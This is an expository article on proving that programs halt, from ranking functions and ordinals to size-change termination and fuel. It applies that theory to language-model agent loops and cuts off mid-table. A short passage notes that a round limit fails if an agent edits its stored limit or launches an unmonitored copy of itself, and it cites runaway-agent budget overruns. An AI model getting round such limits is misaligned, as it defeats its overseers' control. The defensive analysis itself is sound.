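# Proving that learned and self-modifying agent procedures halt

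## What it means for a procedure to halt, and why a falling rank proves it

Termination analysis is the study of whether programs finish. A program *halts*, or *terminates*, if it finishes after finitely many steps; otherwise it runs forever. For most of its history, the field dealt with programs that people wrote by hand, such as sorting routines and device drivers.

The question of whether a procedure halts also arises for AI agents. An agent procedure is a program that repeatedly calls a learned model, usually a large language model, and acts on its output. It may loop until the model reports that a task is complete, call itself on parts of the task, start other agents, or rewrite its own code. People who rely on such a procedure may want a guarantee that it finishes. One can try to prove this in advance. The classical proof assigns each state of the procedure a quantity that falls at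 every step and cannot fall forever. One can also stop the procedure from outside after a fixed time or number of rounds. If an agent replaces itself with a new version, one can require it to prove the new version sound first, accept weaker guarantees about an endless sequence of versions, or give up on checking every case automatically. All these approaches draw on a small body of theory decades older than the models.

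### States, steps and endless runs

In a termination proof, a procedure is a set of states and a list of possible steps. A state records the values of the variables, the place in the code, the contents of memory, and anything else that affects what happens next. A step is a pair (s, s′) such that the procedure can move from s to s′. The survey *Termination Analysis of Linear-Constraint Programs* (Ben-Amram, Genaim and Ouaknine, 2025) defines a run as a sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂, … in which each state leads to the next by a step. The procedure terminates from s₀ if no endless run begins there, and it is said simply to terminate if this holds for every allowed starting state.

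Whether a procedure halts can depend on which starting values are allowed. One loop in the survey replaces x by −2x + 1 while x is at least 0. It stops within two steps from any whole number, but it never stops from x = 1/3, because −2/3 + 1 is 1/3 again.

A state may have several possible next states, for instance because the procedure reads input or makes a random choice. In the lecture slides *Termination Analysis*, Urban therefore distinguishes programs that *may* terminate, meaning that at least one run is finite, from programs that *must* terminate, meaning that every run is finite. A guarantee that a procedure halts requires the second property.

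### Orders in which nothing falls forever

Watching a procedure finish a thousand times doesn't prove that it will finish the next time. A proof has to cover every run, and it uses a special kind of order to do this.

An order is *well-founded* if it has no endless descending sequence. *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the equivalent condition that every non-empty collection of elements contains one with nothing in the collection below it. The natural numbers 0, 1, 2, … are well-founded, since a sequence that starts at 7 can fall at most seven times. The positive real numbers are not, because the sequence 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … falls forever without reaching zero.

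This failure matters in practice because many measures of progress are real numbers. An agent whose estimated error shrinks in every round may still run forever, making smaller and smaller gains. To rule this out, we can require each fall to exceed some fixed positive amount δ. *Ranking Function Synthesis for Linear Lasso Programs* (2014), a thesis on automated termination proofs, then divides the measure by δ and rounds up, which gives a natural number that still falls at every step.

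A single number is often awkward to find, however. Li and colleagues use the following loop, in which x and y are whole numbers of any size: as long as x is positive, subtract y from x, then add 1 to y. If y starts out negative, x grows at first, so x on its own is no measure of progress. Nor is any formula ax + by + c with constant a, b and c, as they show with a short calculation. What works is a pair of numbers. While y is 0 or less, take the pair (1 − y, x); once y is positive, take (0, x), and count a negative x as 0. A run from x = 2 and y = −2 looks like this:

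| Steps taken | x | y | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | −2 | (3, 2) |
| 1 | 4 | −1 | (2, 4) |
| 2 | 5 | 0 | (1, 5) |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | (0, 5) |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | (0, 4) |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | (0, 2) |
| 6 | −1 | 4 | (0, 0) |

The pairs fall in *lexicographic order*, which compares tuples by their first differing entry, as a dictionary compares words. So (2, 4) is below (3, 2), even though 4 is greater than 2. No sequence of such pairs can fall forever. The left entry is a natural number that never rises, so it can fall only finitely many times. After its last fall, the right entry must fall at every step, and it too can do so only finitely many times.

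*Ordinals* extend counting past the finite numbers and put such pairs in a single order. The first ordinal after all the natural numbers 0, 1, 2, … is ω. It is followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on, then ω·2, later ω·3, and, after every ω·k, ω². The pair (a, b) corresponds to ω·a + b, so the run in the table starts at ω·3 + 2. Every descending sequence of ordinals is finite, but its starting point need not determine its length. A step down from ω leads to a natural number, which can be arbitrarily large, and the number of remaining steps has no limit until that step is taken.

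Some procedures always halt even though nobody can bound the number of steps beforehand. The 2014 thesis contains one such program, which first sets a variable q to an arbitrary value and then counts q down. If the starting state had a natural number n as its measure, the run could take at most n steps, but the first step can set q to a value larger than n. The starting state therefore needs a measure of at least ω. The same is true of an agent that writes a finite task list, with no limit on its length, and then works through it.

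Triples of natural numbers, in dictionary order, give the ordinals below ω³. Tuples of every finite length give those below ω^ω, provided that longer tuples rank above shorter ones. This condition is needed because plain dictionary order on words of any length is not well-founded. For example, the sequence b, ab, aab, aaab, … moves towards the front of the dictionary forever. Beyond ω^ω are towers such as ω^(ω^ω), and the first ordinal above all the finite towers is ε₀, which also marks a limit on what ordinary arithmetic can prove about halting.

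### The ranking theorem

A *ranking function* assigns a *rank*, an element of a well-founded order, to every state the procedure can reach, so that the rank falls at every possible step. Ben-Amram and colleagues trace the idea to Alan Turing in the late 1940s and credit Robert Floyd with popularizing it in 1967. A procedure terminates if and only if it has a ranking function.

A procedure with a ranking function has no endless runs. Suppose it had one, s₀, s₁, s₂, …. Because the rank falls at every step, the ranks of these states would form an endless descending sequence in a well-founded order, and no such sequence exists. *Proving programs terminate using well orderings, Ramsey Theory, and Matrices* (2011) attributes the general form of this argument to Floyd.

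Conversely, suppose the procedure terminates. Ben-Amram and colleagues use each reachable state as its own rank and place state t below state s whenever the procedure can get from s to t. An infinite descent in this order would give an infinite run, which termination rules out, so the order is well-founded.

The ranks can also be ordinals. A state with no next state has rank 0, and every other state has the smallest ordinal greater than the ranks of all its possible next states. If a procedure terminates, this gives every reachable state a rank. If a reachable state had no rank, at least one of its next states would have none either, nor would one of the states after that, and so on forever. These states would form an endless run, which a terminating procedure does not have.

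The 2014 thesis uses nearly the same construction, but justifies it by noting that the graph of states is acyclic, meaning that no state ever recurs. This is not enough when there are infinitely many states, because a counter that increases forever never repeats a value and never halts. The proof requires that there be no infinite paths, which termination guarantees. For the same reason, checking for repeated states can miss runaway agents.

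In simple cases the rank is a natural number. If every state has at most one next state, the rank can be the number of steps left, as *Complexity Bounds for Ordinal-Based Termination* (2014) observes. If every state has finitely many next states, it can be the length of the longest remaining run. Infinite ordinals are necessary only where a single step can have infinitely many outcomes, but they are often convenient even when they aren't necessary. In the loop with x and y, the pair is much easier to write down and check than the number of steps left, which is the smallest n for which x − ny − n(n − 1)/2 is zero or less.

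None of this gives a method for finding a rank, because every construction in the converse depends on every step the procedure will take. Computing the number of steps left requires running the procedure and counting them, and if the procedure never halts, the count never ends. The 2011 paper describes the order obtained this way as "perhaps contrived".

Ben-Amram and colleagues point out that searching for a rank of any form is as hard as the termination problem itself, so practical methods look for ranks of a particular form. The simplest is a linear formula in the variables. Bagnara, Mesnard and colleagues (2010) report in *The Automatic Synthesis of Linear Ranking Functions* that many terminating loops have one. For loops over rational numbers whose steps are linear equations and inequalities, an algorithm finds a linear rank in polynomial time whenever one exists. Over the whole numbers,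 the same search is coNP-complete, so nobody knows an efficient algorithm and most computer scientists expect none.

Under this restriction, a procedure can halt and still have no rank of the chosen form, as a two-variable loop from the survey shows. As long as x and y are at least 1 and x is at least y, the loop doubles x and triples y. It halts because y overtakes x. The number of steps left grows with the logarithm of x/y, and no linear formula is a rank for the loop. Failure to find a rank of the chosen form is therefore only weak evidence that a procedure runs forever.

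### The halting problem, and the harder problem behind it

Better search cannot remove this difficulty altogether. The *halting problem* is to decide whether a given program halts on a given input, and Turing proved in 1936 that no program solves it. If a program H did solve it, we could write a program D that takes the text of any program p and uses H to find out whether p halts when given its own text. D loops forever if H outputs yes and halts if H outputs no. When given its own text, D would then halt exactly if it does not halt, which is a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

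Deciding whether a program halts from every start is harder still than deciding whether it halts from one. If a program halts from a given start, running it for long enough will show this. When there are infinitely many starts, waiting can't confirm that they all halt, because infinitely many runs would have to finish. Even an imaginary device that solved the halting problem would not be enough. It could check the starts one by one and eventually find an endless run if there were one, but otherwise it would search forever.

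The famous Collatz procedure is short: halve a number if it is even, triple it and add one if it is odd, and stop at 1. Yet nobody knows whether it halts from every positive whole number. Ben-Amram and colleagues report that halting is undecidable even for programs with two counters whose only instructions add one, subtract one, or branch on whether a counter is positive.

A method is *sound* if everything it accepts is right and *complete* if it accepts everything that is right. Turing's result rules out an automatic method that always halts and is both. It still allows sound methods that sometimes give up. Cook, Podelski and Rybalchenko (2011), in *Proving Program Termination*, remark that a tool which may answer "unknown" is trivially possible, since it could give that answer every time. The difficulty is in making that answer rare. The designer of an agent procedure can also choose a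 program whose rank is easy to see, a freedom outside the theorem's scope.

### Why a log cannot refute halting

A *safety property* is a claim that something never happens, for example that an agent never deletes a file outside its own folder. If the claim is false, a finite record is enough to disprove it, in this case the log up to and including the deletion. An *eventuality* is a claim that something happens at some time. No finite record can disprove it, because the event could still happen after the record ends.

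Termination is an eventuality. Li and colleagues call it a "liveness property", the broader term in the literature. A log of ten million steps without a halt doesn't refute termination, because the procedure could still halt at the next step. But "it halts within 1,000 rounds" is a safety property, and a run that starts round 1,001 refutes it.

A ranking function lets one check step by step that a procedure eventually halts. If the rank fails to fall, it fails at a particular step, and the states before and after that step show the failure. *Synthesizing Ranking Functions* describes termination provers that use this property. They reduce termination to the safety property that no state recurs in a way the current termination argument does not cover, and they call on tools that generate ranking functions to extend the argument.

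The proof must establish separately that the order is well-founded, because checking that the rank falls at each step does not show this. A monitor that only checked whether a number had fallen would approve every step of the sequence 1, 1/2, 1/4, …, which never ends.

### When a step calls a model or changes the code

The ranking theorem does not restrict what counts as a step, so it applies to agents without changes. A learned model makes the theorem's conditions harder to prove in two ways.

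Language models usually produce text by random sampling, so one state has many possible next states, and the list of steps has to include every step that has any chance of occurring. A loop that ends when the model outputs "done" can therefore run forever if some other output is possible in every round. In Urban's terms, the loop may terminate, but it is not true that it must. The endless run may have probability zero, and there is disagreement about whether it can then be ignored.

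The steps are also hard to describe. A few inequalities capture a linear loop, but nobody has a comparably short description of which outputs a network with billions of parameters can give for which inputs. For such cases, the survey by Ben-Amram and colleagues uses an old device from program verification, an instruction that returns an arbitrary whole number and stands in for expressions that linear arithmetic cannot model. One can treat the model's output as arbitrary too, and look for a rank that falls whatever the model produces. This is sound, because the model's actual outputs are among the arbitrary ones. It is not complete, since a procedure that halts only because its model gives sensible outputs has no rank under this description.

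For some agents, a falling rank is easy to find. Suppose an agent has a fixed list of tasks and at most five attempts at each. Its rank is the pair (tasks left, attempts left on the current task). A success or a fifth failure lowers the number of tasks left and resets the attempts to five. Any other failure lowers the number of attempts left. The rank therefore falls in every round, however badly the model performs, provided that each call to the model returns. But if the model may add tasks to the list, the number of tasks left can rise, and the proof fails.

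The theory also covers a procedure that rewrites itself, provided its code is treated as part of the state. Each state then consists of a program and a memory, and a fixed interpreter executes the next instruction of whatever program the state currently contains. The rule for taking a step therefore stays the same even when the code changes. Ben-Amram and colleagues use a limited form of this technique when they turn a program with many locations into a single loop by storing the current location in an extra variable.

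The ranking theorem still holds for self-modifying procedures, but it requires proving much more. The rank has to cover every program that a rewrite could install, and it has to fall across the rewrite as well. A proof about the old code covers only the states that contain that code. If a rewrite can install any program, it can install one that loops forever, so no rank exists. A guarantee of halting therefore requires restricting rewrites. For example, if the number of rewrites is limited and every new program has its own ranking function, the pair (rewrites left, rank under the current program) falls at every step. No automatic procedure can determine in every case whether a proposed program has a ranking function, because that is equivalent to determining whether the program halts on all inputs.

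## The case for proving descent before a procedure runs

In program verification, whoever wants to run a procedure must supply a ranking function, along with a proof that the rank falls wherever this isn't obvious. A checker accepts or rejects what they supply, and the procedure runs only if it passes. This avoids having to decide whether an arbitrary program has a ranking function.

This works because checking a proof of descent is easier than finding one. If the steps and the rank are linear, a program can confirm that the rank falls at each step without being given a proof. If the rank multiplies whole-number variables together, no program can decide in every case whether it falls, but a program can still check a written proof line by line, and that check always finishes. The check is the same whether a programmer worked out the rank or a language model guessed it.

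In return, a proof of descent guarantees halting even on hostile input. *Proving Programs Terminate using Well-Founded Orderings, Ramsey's Theorem, and Matrices* (Gasarch, 2011) covers programs that ask a user for input in every round, and counts such a program as terminating only if no user, however malicious, can keep it running forever. An agent's input includes the documents it reads, so by the same standard its procedure must halt whatever those documents contain.

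### Turing's factorial routine

Turing (1949) asked programmers to prove that a routine halts by using a decreasing quantity when electronic computers were still new. He presented *Checking a large routine* at the conference that inaugurated the EDSAC, an early computer in Cambridge. As Apt and Olderog (2019) recount in *Fifty Years of Hoare's Logic*, he wanted the programmer to write down assertions that a second person could check one at a time. To show that the routine ends, the programmer also makes an assertion about "a quantity which is asserted to decrease continually and vanish when the machine stops".

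His example computes the factorial n! = 1·2·…·n using only addition. An outer loop raises r from 1 to n. For each r below n, an inner loop counts s from 1 to r and adds r! to the running total each time, which turns r! into (r + 1)!. For this routine Turing offered an ordinal, in today's notation

ω²·(n − r) + ω·(r − s) + k,

where k marks the place in the flowchart. It is 6 at the start, 5 and 4 in the outer loop, 3, 2 and 1 in the inner loop, and 0 at the end. Most steps lower k. A step that begins a new round of the inner loop raises k but lowers r − s, and a step that begins a new round of the outer loop lowers n − r.

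He then gave an ordinary integer for the same routine, 2⁸⁰(n − r) + 2⁴⁰(r − s) + k. Wiedijk (2016), in *A large routine*, notes that the paper assumes a machine with 40-bit words. Therefore r − s and k stay below 2⁴⁰, and a fall of 1 in n − r outweighs any increase in the smaller terms. The integer gives an upper limit on the number of steps, which the ordinal doesn't, but the ordinal works for numbers of any size.

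Both formulas need some care with s, which keeps its old value after the inner loop ends. When n = 3, r and s are both 2 just before the inner loop starts for the second time, so r − s is 0. Setting s back to 1 raises r − s to 1 while n − r stays the same, so the rank goes up. The fix is to count s as 1 whenever the inner loop isn't running. A human reader can easily overlook this detail, but a program that checks every step will reject the formula until someone settles it. Filliâtre's *Proof from Turing's Checking a Large Routine (1949)* carries the proof over to Why3, a verification tool of this kind, and gives the outer loop its own decreasing quantity, n − r.

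Robert Floyd turned Turing's approach into a fully formal method in 1967. Each loop in a flowchart receives an *invariant*, an assertion that holds whenever a run reaches a chosen point in that loop, and Floyd gave rules for carrying assertions across each test and assignment. Termination proofs need invariants too. In Turing's outer loop, −r and n − r both fall in every round. The value of −r could go on falling forever, but the invariant that r never exceeds n keeps n − r from dropping below 0.

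*How to Verify a Turing Machine with Dafny* (2026) relies on an invariant in the same way. It uses Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, to prove that a machine for recognizing powers of two always halts. The machine repeatedly halves the number of zeroes on its tape. Its rank is a lexicographically ordered tuple of four entries that includes the number of zeroes at the last halving. Halving lowers a number only if the number isn't 0, so the proof also has to establish the invariant that the machine never starts a halving with fewer than two zeroes.

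### Linear, multiphase and lexicographic ranks

Whether an automated prover finds a rank can depend entirely on the form of rank it searches for. The loop from the previous section is an example. It replaces x with x − y and y with y + 1 while x is positive.

Suppose the rank is linear, f = ax + by + c. One step lowers f by

f(x, y) − f(x − y, y + 1) = ay − b,

and this has to be positive for every whole number y. If a is not 0, then ay − b is negative for some y, because it changes sign somewhere as y runs through the whole numbers. If a is 0, the fall is −b, so b must be negative. But then by + c sinks below any fixed limit as y grows, while x can still be positive, so f has no lowest value. No choice of a, b and c works.

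The later part of the run, where y is at least 1, does have a linear rank, namely x, which falls by y at each step. Provers find such ranks with Farkas' lemma, on which Ben-Amram and colleagues rely heavily. A rank must satisfy its conditions in infinitely many states, and the lemma reduces this to a finite calculation. It states that a linear inequality follows from a consistent list of others exactly when one can derive it by multiplying some of them by non-negative numbers, adding the results, and perhaps weakening the constant. The prover can then solve for the rank's coefficients and these multipliers together.

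A *multiphase* ranking function combines several such ranks in sequence. Li and colleagues give (−y, x) for this loop. In the first phase, −y is at least 0 and falls at every step, while x may change in any way. Once −y is negative, it stays negative, and x must fall at every step. In general, each step must lower some entry that is not yet negative, and every earlier entry must be negative both before and after the step. Since there are finitely many phases and each can last only finitely many steps, the loop ends.

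Both entries of the *lexicographic* pair from the previous section must be at least 0 whenever a step begins, so the first entry has to be defined by cases, as 1 − y while y is 0 or less and as 0 afterwards. The multiphase function has to meet a different condition and doesn't need this case distinction.

The loop also has a rank that is a single natural number. *Feedback & Synthesis in LLM-Assisted Termination Proofs* (Medley and Manolios, 2026) gives a quadratic rank for nearly the same procedure, in which y has the opposite sign. Changing the sign back turns that rank into 2x + (y − 1)², which falls by 1 at every step. The table shows all three through the run from x = 2 and y = −2, with the lexicographic rank written as an ordinal.

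| x, y | Lexicographic rank | Multiphase (−y, x) | 2x + (y − 1)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, −2 | ω·3 + 2 | (2, 2) | 13 |
| 4, −1 | ω·2 + 4 | (1, 4) | 12 |
| 5, 0 | ω + 5 | (0, 5) | 11 |
| 5, 1 | 5 | (−1, 5) | 10 |
| 4, 2 | 4 | (−2, 4) | 9 |
| 2, 3 | 2 | (−3, 2) | 8 |
| −1, 4 | loop exits | loop exits | loop exits |

The quadratic rank shows that the loop takes at most 13 steps, though it takes only six. An ordinal of ω·3 + 2 gives no such limit, but its parts are linear, and linear conditions are much easier for a prover to solve. A prover that searched only for linear ranks would have failed on this loop, but adding multiphase ranks to its search would have let it succeed.

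### Recursive calls

To prove that a recursive function halts, one has to show that its chain of calls can't go on forever. In 2001, Chin Soon Lee, Neil Jones and Amir Ben-Amram introduced *size-change termination*, a method for showing this without guessing a rank for the whole function.

A function of two natural numbers might compute f(x, y) by calling f(y, x − 1) as long as both are positive. Neither argument is sure to decrease from one call to the next. For example, f(2, 5) calls f(5, 1), which has a larger first argument. But each call moves the first value to the second position and subtracts 1, and moves the second value to the first position unchanged. After two calls, each value is back in its original position and smaller by 1.

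A *size-change graph* records how the sizes of a function's arguments change in a call. It has an arrow from an old argument to a new one if the new one is certainly no larger, and the arrow is marked if the new one is certainly smaller. The function terminates if every endless sequence of calls would contain a chain of arrows with infinitely many marks, because some value would then have to decrease infinitely often, which is impossible in a well-founded order.

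One can test this condition without examining endless sequences. Joining the graphs of two successive calls gives a graph for the pair. There are only finitely many graphs on a given number of arguments (at most 81 for two arguments, since each of the four possible arrows is absent, plain or marked), so repeated joining eventually produces nothing new. The condition holds exactly when every graph that stays the same when joined to itself has a marked arrow from some argument back to that same argument. In the example, the graph for two calls stays the same when joined to itself and has such an arrow, so it passes. However, the number of graphs can grow exponentially with the number of arguments, and the problem is PSPACE-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

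The test takes any sequence of calls as possible, including sequences that never occur. ACL2s, a version of the theorem prover ACL2, narrows this down with a *calling-context graph*. Medley and Manolios explain it with a function on natural numbers that has two recursive calls:

- if x is positive and less than y, it calls f(3x, 2y);
- if x is greater than y, it calls f(x, y + 1).

Each call is a point in the graph, and an arrow leads from one call to another unless ACL2s can prove that the other never directly follows it. Here the first call can lead to itself or to the second, but the second can lead only to itself, because adding 1 to a y below x never makes it greater than x. A run can therefore switch calls at most once, from the first to the second. An endless run would eventually have to repeat one of the two forever, so ACL2s only needs to rule that out for each call separately.

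Repeating the second call brings y closer to x, so x − y falls. ACL2s finds no proof for the first call. It returns this one cycle to the user as a *termination core*, a smaller function that triples x and doubles y while x is positive and less than y. A rank for it is not hard to find by hand. Each step reduces y/x by a third of its value, which is more than 1/3 because y/x is greater than 1. So 3y/x, rounded down, is a natural number that falls at every step. Once the user supplies a rank and ACL2s confirms it, the proof for the whole function is complete.

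If ACL2s fails to detect that one call can't follow another, the graph has an extra arrow. That can make a proof harder to find, but it can't make an invalid one pass.

### Several partial ranks, and a trap

Suppose one agent drafts a report and another edits it. The drafter resolves a comment by adding a paragraph. The editor cuts a paragraph and leaves a comment explaining why. Every step reduces either the number of comments or the number of paragraphs, and both are natural numbers. Yet if the agents take turns, they never finish. A report that starts with two comments and one paragraph goes to one comment and two paragraphs, then back to two comments and one paragraph.

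The mistake is tempting because replacing one complicated rank with several simple ones is a legitimate technique, called *disjunctive well-foundedness*, which Andreas Podelski and Andrey Rybalchenko introduced in 2004. It uses a finite list of well-founded relations, such as "x is smaller than before" and "y is smaller than before". Whenever a run can get from a state s to a state t in one or more steps, the pair (s, t) must belong to at least one relation on the list. The two agents meet this condition for single steps but violate it after two, when both numbers are back at their old values.

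A procedure halts if the first and last states of every stretch of a run, not only of every single step, are related by one of finitely many well-founded relations. This follows from Ramsey's theorem. Suppose an endless run s₀, s₁, s₂, … satisfied the condition. For every two positions i < j, color the pair with the number of a relation that contains (sᵢ, sⱼ). Because there are finitely many colors, Ramsey's theorem guarantees an infinite set of positions among which every pair has the same color. The states at these positions would descend forever in a single well-founded relation, which is impossible.

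The theorem has a short proof. Position 0 forms pairs with infinitely many later positions, and there are finitely many colors, so one color occurs infinitely often. Keep only the later positions that have this color with position 0, take the first of them, and repeat. The positions taken, starting with position 0, form an infinite sequence in which each has a single color with all the later ones. Infinitely many of them share the same color, and these form the required set. The same theorem justifies the finite test for size-change termination.

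Gasarch compares the two styles of proof on a program with four variables, w, x, y and z. In every round the user chooses one of three moves: lower w by 1 and raise x by any amount, lower x by 1 and raise y by any amount, or lower y by 1 and raise z by any amount. The program stops when any variable reaches 0. The proof by lexicographic rank shows that each single move lowers the tuple (w, x, y, z). The proof by Ramsey's theorem uses no tuples but has to cover every stretch of the run. If the first move occurs in a stretch, w is lower at the end, since nothing raises w. If the first move doesn't occur but the second does, x is lower. If only the third occurs, y is lower.

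A program can do part of this reasoning. Gasarch describes a technique of Ben-Amram's that represents each move by a matrix. Each entry is the known difference between a new variable and an old one, or ∞ if nothing is known. To combine two moves, one multiplies their matrices with addition in place of multiplication and the minimum in place of addition. A negative number on the diagonal means that a variable has fallen. For the two agents, the drafting matrix has −1 and 1 on its diagonal, and the editing matrix has 1 and −1. Their product has 0 and 0, which reveals the loop because neither variable has fallen after both moves.

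A list of relations also suits automated search. A prover can look for a stretch of a run that the list doesn't cover, find a rank for that stretch and add the resulting relation to the list. Tsukada, Unno and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Primal-Dual Perspective on Program Verification Algorithms (Extended Version)* that this lets the prover accumulate partial arguments, so each addition is progress. With a single ranking function, a new stretch may force the prover to start over.

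### Why proof assistants insist on termination

Verification researchers apply their rule most strictly in their own tools. In ACL2, Lean and Rocq, people write definitions and proofs for a machine to check. Medley and Manolios note that all three require a termination proof for every function added to the logic.

An endless definition can make the logic inconsistent. Suppose someone defines f(x) = f(x) + 1. As a program, this only calls itself forever, but as an equation about numbers, it gives 0 = 1 once one subtracts f(x) from both sides, and from 0 = 1 one can prove anything. Even the pattern f(x) = f(x), which is harmless as an equation because it is true of every function, would be dangerous in Lean and Rocq, because a proof in these systems is itself a kind of program. If the systems accepted endless recursion, one could declare a function that returns a proof of a false statement,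 and define it by having it call itself on the same input. The function would never return anything, but it would have the right type, so the system would count the false statement as proved.

Proofs by induction on a recursive function also depend on termination. To prove a claim about all inputs, one first proves it for inputs where the function stops at once, then proves it for every other input, assuming it holds for the input of the recursive call. This is valid because every chain of calls ends at an input where the function stops at once. If a function called itself on the same input, the second step would only require proving that if the claim holds for x, it holds for x. This is trivially true, so the method would prove every claim.

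Proof assistants enforce termination in different ways. ACL2 requires each recursive call to be smaller than the last under a well-founded relation. Rocq accepts a function if each recursive call works on a part of the original argument, such as the rest of a list after its first element, and supports well-founded recursion for other cases. In Lean, users can specify a quantity that decreases with each call and prove that it does. All three reject functions that terminate if the user can't prove it. Their designers accept this because a single bad definition could invalidate every theorem that depends on it. Users therefore have to trust the termination checker, and such checkers have had bugs.

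### Programs that halt but fail the check

One objection to requiring a proof of descent is that it rejects many procedures that would have finished. Provers fail on more than famous puzzles like Collatz. Li and colleagues ran several provers on 358 C programs, all of which terminate. Two established tools, AProVE and UAutomizer, each proved about 79 percent of them and left about 75 unproved. Better tools could reduce these failures but never eliminate them, because a sound method that always halts can't also be complete.

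The search for a proof may not end. Tsukada and colleagues show that the kind of search they study can run forever if it can't express a proof that works. The guarantee still holds, because the checker is a separate program that does halt, and a user can stop the search at any time and treat the procedure as unproved. But whoever wrote a rejected procedure may not learn whether the procedure is faulty or the prover is too weak.

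Defenders of the strict rule can reply that a failed proof shows what still needs to be proved. ACL2s returned one small cycle, and a few lines of arithmetic settled it. Fixing the form of the rank also makes failure more informative. For a linear loop, a prover can establish that no linear rank exists, so the author knows to try another form.

The author can also change the procedure. In the previous section's agent, the number of tasks is not a rank because the model may add tasks to its list. Suppose every task has a level, and completing a task may create new tasks only at lower levels. Then the agent resembles Gasarch's program with four variables. The numbers of tasks at each level, listed from the highest level down, form a tuple that falls in lexicographic order with every completed task, however many new ones the model adds. However, the agent can't add a task at the same level as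 the one it is working on, even when the work turns out to require it.

Whether these drawbacks are acceptable depends on how much harm an endless run would do. In a proof assistant, an endless definition can make everything else worthless, so it makes sense to reject many good definitions to keep out one bad one. A similar argument applies to a device driver that can freeze a whole computer. The argument is weaker for an agent that someone can switch off with little loss, because requiring a proof of descent may prevent more useful work than it saves.

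Authors can always satisfy the checker by adding a counter that starts at some number, falls by 1 in each round and stops the procedure at 0. The counter is then a valid rank, and the proof takes one line. But this rank proves less than the others in this section, because the counter may reach 0 before the procedure has finished its task. By contrast, when the loop with x and y ends, x is no longer positive, and when Turing's routine ends, it has computed n!.

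## The case for stopping agents with external limits

Most people who build agents don't prove that the agents halt. They count an agent's rounds and stop it when the count reaches a limit. Such a counter shows less than a rank that measures progress on the task, but it works without a description of what each step can do. A proof of descent requires that description, and nobody has a useful one for a large language model.

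OpenAI's *Running agents*, part of the documentation for its agent toolkit, describes a typical loop. In each turn, a program calls the model. If the model returns a final answer, the loop ends. If it requests tools, such as a web search, the program runs them, adds the results to the conversation and calls the model again. If it hands the task to another agent, the loop continues with that agent. Since the model might never return a final answer, the program also counts turns and raises an error if they exceed a set maximum. LangChain's toolkit LangGraph also limits steps, and LangChain's *GraphRecursionError* says that this "prevents infinite loops." Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, compared eight toolkits and found limits on both rounds and time in all of them.

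Leaving such limits out can be expensive. Ye and Tan describe a case from late 2025 in which two of four research agents kept asking each other for clarification. The loop cost $47,000 and ran for eleven days before anyone noticed. *Token Budgets* (2026) lists 63 confirmed cases of agents overrunning their budgets between 2023 and 2026. Because the catalog collects only overruns, it can't show how common they are.

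Telling the model about the limit is not enough. Ye and Tan cite earlier work in which models often exceeded a tight budget of tokens (words or pieces of words) stated in the prompt. They therefore enforce the limit with a separate monitor, which checks usage after each action and halts the agent at the limit "regardless of agent behavior".

### The counter as a rank

Suppose a monitor limits an agent to 20 rounds. The number of rounds left starts at 20, falls by 1 in every round, and can't go below 0 because the monitor blocks further rounds at 0. This number is therefore a ranking function. The proof doesn't depend on the model or its input, so the guarantee still holds if the agent reads hostile documents or the model changes.

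The guarantee that the agent halts also holds under self-modification, even if a rewrite can install any program. Whatever the new program does, it runs inside the same counted loop, and the number of rounds left keeps falling.

This argument assumes that every round finishes and that the agent cannot alter or bypass the counter. The first assumption fails if a single call to a model or tool never returns. The second fails if the agent can edit the file that stores the limit or start an unmonitored copy of itself, because the rank may then rise again or stop applying.

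Limits on tokens or money also guarantee halting, as long as every call uses at least some fixed amount. However, the last call can exceed the limit, because a call's usage is measured only after the call ends. In one of Ye and Tan's trials, an agent with a limit of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the monitor stopped it.

### Fuel

Users of proof assistants use the same device to define functions that the termination checker would otherwise reject. They give the function an extra argument, a natural number called *fuel*. Each recursive call receives one unit less, and when the fuel reaches zero the function stops, even if it has not finished. As *While Loops in Coq* (2023) explains, Coq (the former name of Rocq) accepts such a definition because it can verify that the fuel decreases with every call.

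Even the Collatz procedure passes in this form:

- collatz(0, x) returns "out of fuel";
- collatz(f + 1, x) returns "reached 1" if x is 1, and otherwise calls collatz(f, y), where y is x/2 if x is even and 3x + 1 if x is odd.

From x = 27, the original procedure takes 111 steps to reach 1. With 100 units of fuel, the function returns "out of fuel", and with 200 it returns "reached 1". The first result doesn't show whether the procedure would reach 1 with more fuel.

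To learn something about the original function, one has to prove that the fuel never runs out. *Inductive Reasoning for Coinductive Types* (2023) calls fuel a "common trick" and includes this requirement in its description. *A Coq Mechanization of JavaScript Regular Expression Semantics* (2024) gives such a proof for the part of JavaScript that searches text for patterns. One function, which handles repeated patterns, doesn't pass Coq's termination check. The paper adds fuel, computes the amount from the sizes of the pattern and the text, and proves that this amount is always enough. This proof shows that the original function halts as well.

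For an agent, the corresponding proof would have to show that the model always finishes its task within a fixed number of rounds, such as 20. Nobody can prove this for a language model on open-ended tasks, so developers set the limit from experience.

### Stopping when the drafts settle

A fixed number of rounds is too many for some tasks and too few for others. Shrivastava (2026), in *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*, tried to replace it with a rule based on the text. In the paper's loop, a Writer agent drafts an answer, a Critic agent comments on it, and the Writer revises. A small model turns each draft into a vector of 384 numbers, and the distance between two drafts is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors. The loop stops when this distance stays below 0.06 for two rounds in a row. In the full version, it also stops when the Critic approves the draft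 or when a quality score from another model stops rising.

Shrivastava withdrew the project's earlier claim that revision is a contraction, meaning that each round shrinks the distance between any two drafts by at least some fixed factor. If that were true, the distance between successive drafts would eventually fall below 0.06. But nobody has shown that such a factor exists for a language model, and the same prompt can produce different text each time. The remaining conjecture is that the distance between successive drafts doesn't increase, on average, from round to round. Even if true, this wouldn't guarantee halting, because the distance could level off above 0.06.

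The paper's termination theorem therefore depends entirely on a cap. It states that the loop halts within a maximum number of rounds for any sequence of drafts, even one chosen by an adversary. The proof is that the round number rises by 1 each time and no setting can switch the cap off. In the paper's simplified code, the stopping rule always continues after round 1 without checking the cap, so it would miss a cap of one round, but the surrounding loop counts to the same maximum and still stops.

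Shrivastava tested the rules on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several passages. For each question he generated six rounds of drafts once, then worked out where each rule would have stopped. The table compares each rule with running all six rounds on the 60 test questions. Quality is scored from 0 to 1, and six rounds averaged 0.670.

| Stopping rule | Average rounds | Tokens used | Change in quality |
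|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts stop changing | 3.92 | −38% | −0.004 |
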